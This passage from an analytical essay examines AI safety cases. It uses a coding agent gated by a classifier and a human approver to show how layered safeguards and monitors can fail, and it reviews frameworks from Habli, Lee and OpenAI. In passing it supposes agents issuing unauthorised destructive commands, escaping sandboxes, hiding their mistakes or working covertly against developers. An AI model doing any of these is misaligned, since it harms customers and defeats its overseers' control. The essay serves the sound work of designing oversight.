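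10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5.

Now suppose the approver knows that the classifier has checked every command he sees, and he comes to trust it. He skims, and misses 90% of the destructive commands that the classifier passes. Then the number is

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 45.

| | Approver reads each command | Approver trusts the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands produced | 1,000 | 1,000 |
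| Passed by the classifier | 50 | 50 |
| Rejected by the approver | 45 | 5 |
| Run on customers' servers | 5 | 45 |
| Share that runs | 0.5% | 4.5% |

The assigned functions are the same in both columns, as are the approver's job description and the safety case's sentence about him. But he cuts the number of commands that run by a factor of ten in the first column and only 1.1 in the second, where the top claim is false.

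The 90% figure is invented, but Anthropic's paid testers missed about 95% of the dangerous commands that the company's classifier missed. However, the testers were poor at catching dangerous commands in general.

Testing the approver with the classifier turned off is quick but may not reveal the problem. If he knows it is off, he reads carefully and misses 10%, a result that is correct for an approver who works alone. To learn what he contributes behind the classifier, the company has to keep it running and plant commands that it passes, without telling him.

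A related problem arises even without misplaced trust if the approver tends to miss the same commands as the classifier. Suppose he would miss 90% of the 50 commands that the classifier passes and 10% of the other 950. On an ordinary mixture of 1,000 commands, he would miss 45 + 95 = 140, or 14%. If a safety case applied this rate to the 50 commands that the classifier passes, its estimate would be seven commands run each year, but the actual number would be 45.

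The top claim doesn't need a miss rate as low as 10%. It holds as long as

0.05 × m < 0.01,

where m is the approver's miss rate for commands that the classifier has passed, so anything below 20% is enough. If he rejects 180 out of 200 such commands in a test, his true miss rate is probably no higher than about 14%, which leaves some margin. The margin disappears if the classifier is also slightly worse than the company thinks, since 0.08 × 0.14 is just over 0.011.

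A claim about a share also doesn't limit the number of lost databases. If a new model proposes ten times as many destructive commands, the same barriers let 50 through instead of five, and the share is still 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI reproduces them on a vast scale. A customer would probably prefer a claim about tasks, such as "at most one task in a million ends in an unauthorised destructive command". Five in 10 million tasks meets that limit, but 45 or 50 does not.

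### The approver's claim, written in full

The claim "the approver catches what the classifier misses" leaves out most of what a reader needs to check it. The version below fills in Weber's four items.

| Item | Entry for the approver |
|---|---|
| Part | The trained reviewer on duty |
| Activity | Rejecting, before they run, more than 80% of the unauthorised destructive commands that the classifier passes |
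| System | The present versions of the model and the classifier, the reviewer, and the software that holds each command until he decides, at this year's workload |
| Goal state | Fewer than one in 100 of the unauthorised destructive commands that the model produces run on a customer's server |

The claim is that this system reaches the goal state partly because the reviewer does this. It is a much clumsier sentence, but somebody could show that it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a claim that expresses a doubt about some point in the tree. The people who write the case have to refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Several findings would defeat the claim about the approver:

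- He misses 20% or more of the commands planted behind the working classifier.
- Some commands run before he decides, or reach customers by a route that avoids him.
- The share that runs stays below one in 100 when the company overrides all his rejections.
- Nobody is on duty at night, though the agent keeps working.
- The company counts a command as authorised whenever the approver has approved it.

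The last of these is easy to overlook. If his own approval counted as authorisation, the goal state would hold no matter how badly he read, so the customer has to give it.

Other findings would leave the claim without support but would not show that it is false. If the supplier has replaced the model since the tests, the approver may still be rejecting 90% of what reaches him, but nobody knows whether he is. The same is true if the planted commands were cruder than real ones. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a team measured from the useful claim it draws from the measurement. Here the measured claim is that the approver rejected 180 of 200 planted commands, and the useful claim is that he rejects about 90% of real ones. Inferring the second from the first requires a reason to think the planted commands are like the real ones.

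They also ask whether evidence would support the opposite claim equally well. A year without complaints could mean that hardly any destructive commands ran, or that customers have not yet looked for the missing files.

### What current frameworks put inside the system

Three recent approaches differ in what they would require the company to include in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety case should cover the whole system around a model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the argument has four parts. An ethics argument weighs safety against other principles, such as fairness and human autonomy. A system argument covers hazards and controls in the wider system. The other two arguments cover models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models, respectively.

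For the coding agent, the classifier would belong in the argument about single-purpose models, and the model in the argument about general-purpose models. The approver would belong in the system argument, because Habli and colleagues count meaningful human oversight as a risk control alongside redundancy and monitoring. This placement is useful because the system argument has to include evidence that each control is suitable. Habli and colleagues also mention that oversight can fail because the AI's reasoning is opaque or because staff don't feel safe disagreeing with it.

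Habli and colleagues argue that even claims about a model's dangerous capabilities usually concern a larger system. For example, a developer's claim that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon assumes a hostile person with access to materials. In their view, the model cannot produce that harm by itself. But their argument does not settle where the larger system ends, and their examples range from a single vehicle to the process of discovering a drug.

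Lee and colleagues are more concerned that the system will change. Safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on well-specified boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and modern AI systems often lack all of these. A company may also use a model that belongs to another firm, which can update it without notice. Suppose an update doubles the number of destructive commands to 2,000 a year, and the classifier misses 15% of them because they look unfamiliar. Even if the approver still rejects nine out of ten of those, 30 commands run, or 1.5%, which makes the top claim false even though the company changed nothing.

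Their answer is a set of reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, with software that keeps the safety case up to date. A "builder" tool updates the case after each round of tests, a "validator" lets a government body or accredited third party check it, and a "registry" stores the validated versions. The registry may be the most useful for function claims, because it would show an assessor which version of the model the approver was using when he earned his credit. None of these tools would detect that he had begun to skim unless somebody measured it.

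OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it does not yet know how to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

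The Indian Express describes three groups of safeguards: alignment training, containment and monitoring. The monitor should detect a high share of misaligned actions, alert an on-call person, and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. The pause does not depend on that person responding. But the monitor and the automatic pause are a single barrier, because nothing will pause the run if the monitor misses the action.

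In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi outlines the guidelines on human decisions, which include written dissents, a statement of the remaining risk, and approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. If all three approvers read the same summary, an error in it gets past all of them, so their approvals are not three separate barriers. thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That also seems right as a point about form, because a list of safeguards supplies one branch of the tree and doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes.

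OpenAI reported by November that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users. An internal advisory group may review the company's conclusions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models get wider access. It makes sense to give the same safeguard different weight at different stages if a safeguard's function depends on the system it is part of.

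The company also expects that if one layer fails, others will prevent or limit the harm. This is the claim about the approver on a larger scale, and it needs the same kind of evidence. The monitor's detection rate for agents that have already escaped their sandbox matters more than its detection rate for misaligned actions in general. An agent skilled enough to escape may also be harder to monitor.

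OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has yet another scope. Its risk assessments cover models that outsiders can use, and internal models only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. Different scopes can suit different purposes, but evidence that a monitor works in a training run does not apply to a customer's server just because one company wrote both documents.

### The critique from safety engineering

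Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) made this criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They criticize the approach adopted by developers of the most advanced models and researchers close to them, which they call "alignment safety cases". Habli is also first author on the BIG argument.

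Their main argument is that AI researchers recommend safety cases because other dangerous industries have used them, but that those industries' record is no reason to trust the results if the researchers do not adopt the relevant techniques.

Feakins and colleagues find assurance through a system's whole life, from the first design decisions to decommissioning, the technique most lacking in alignment safety cases. They find that these cases mostly try to show that an existing model does nothing terrible in tests. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Firing birds at an engine is only one step in a long argument for its safety. They also criticise a published example which claims that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

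Suppose the company tests the approver in the week before launch and he rejects 90% of the planted destructive commands. That result gives no reason to expect that he will still be reading carefully six months later. He might be if the company designs his job to keep him attentive, for example by limiting how many commands he reviews in a day or planting a few test commands every week. An argument that included these design decisions would explain why he catches destructive commands, and the company could use it to see what it must not change.

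The comparison with engines works less well for the model itself. Engineers understand why a turbine blade holds, but nobody understands a large trained network as well. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers therefore have to rely on external tests, which give very low confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting strongly assured guards around the model. So the criticism applies most strongly to the parts that people design, such as the guards, the software that holds commands and the approver's working day.

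Some of the criticism may also be too broad. Buhl and colleagues describe a team that updates a safety case throughout development and consults it when deciding how to train a model. Feakins and colleagues accept that recent work mentions such steps, but they find little detail in it. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, from the same year, address decisions made during development. They are still open to another objection from Feakins and colleagues, that separate safety cases for separate stages hide how the stages affect each other. For example, if training taught an agent to hide its mistakes, the people who write the deployment case need to know.

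Safety cases have an uncertain record in the older industries. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that people adopt them because they seem sensible. They also mention the review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can degenerate into paperwork. In such a safety case, people would have examined only the assigned function.

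### MCAS and the pieces of a function

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when nobody examines a function as a whole. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function, was meant to make the aircraft handle acceptably when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. When a sensor indicated that condition, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in October 2018 and March 2019 false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

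A joint review by American and foreign aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. An evaluation can have this fault even if it covers every part. Engineers can examine the sensor, the software, the tail and the pilots' training one at a time, find each satisfactory, and still miss the danger, which in this case came from how they interacted once the sensor was wrong.

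Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical though egregious example of a failure to validate safety requirements, because the engineers had not dealt with how likely a fault in a single sensor was or how dangerous it would be. Verification, by contrast, checks that the software satisfies its requirements, and they report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. MCAS met its specification when it pushed the nose down in response to a sensor reading that showed a steep angle.

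The safety assessment also counted on the pilots as a safeguard. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct an unintended activation, but had not adequately considered the other alerts that the same fault could set off. The pilots were in the same position as the approver. Their response to one clear problem doesn't show how well they would respond when the failure they are supposed to correct also sets off other alerts.

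MCAS also shows that officially including every part of a system in a safety review is not enough. The regulator certifies whole airplanes, so its scope included the sensor, the software and the pilots' response. Similarly, the coding-agent company could write a safety case that covers every department, have separate teams test the classifier and the approver, and never test the two together.

### When two assessors disagree

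Suppose one assessor tests the approver with the classifier off and reports that he rejects 90% of destructive commands, while another tests him with it on and reports 10%. Both can be right, but only the second result can support the safety case, because the safety case is about the company's whole arrangement.

Real assessors divide their work similarly. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. One of Apollo's four claims is about what training rewarded, and another is about how models have behaved during internal use. Goodfire, another of the four organisations, will analyse the insides of models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. If Goodfire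 found a defect in a training run and Apollo found no attempt at subversion during internal use, neither finding would refute the other.

If two assessors specify the same part, activity, system and goal state for the same year, and one reports that five commands ran while the other reports 45, at least one of them is wrong. Their choice of boundary can't explain the difference, so they should look for the error in the logs.

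A reviewer can compare two safety cases by writing out both claims in full and looking for anything that one case treats as fixed and the other allows to vary. The narrower case makes an assumption about each of these things, which the wider case can test. If the assumption holds, the narrower result can become a branch of the wider case. If it fails, the narrower result is still true of the situation it describes, but nobody should use it for a decision about the wider one. The two top claims must also concern the same loss, because a share of commands cannot be compared directly with a number of ruined customers.

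Suppose the company's assessor treats the approver's workload as fixed at 200 commands a day and finds that 0.5% of the destructive commands run. A regulator includes the sales department in the system. She learns that it plans to double the number of jobs without hiring another approver, and a trial at 400 commands a day shows that he would then miss 40% of what the classifier passes. The share that runs would be

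0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02,

or 2%. Out of 2,000 destructive commands a year, 40 would run. The company's assessor made no mistake about the current workload. But the decision is about next year, when the assumption fails, so the regulator's figure is the one to use.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that drawing the boundary too narrowly is a cause of failure in complex systems, but every part that an assessor adds also needs evidence, so the wider case is not always better. If the regulator had only guessed at the 40%, she would have found a defeater that the company has to answer, but she would not yet have a better estimate. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a red team, whose job is to find faults, should be able to reject a safety case before it reaches the decision-maker. A list of everything the case treats as fixed would be a good place for such a team to start.
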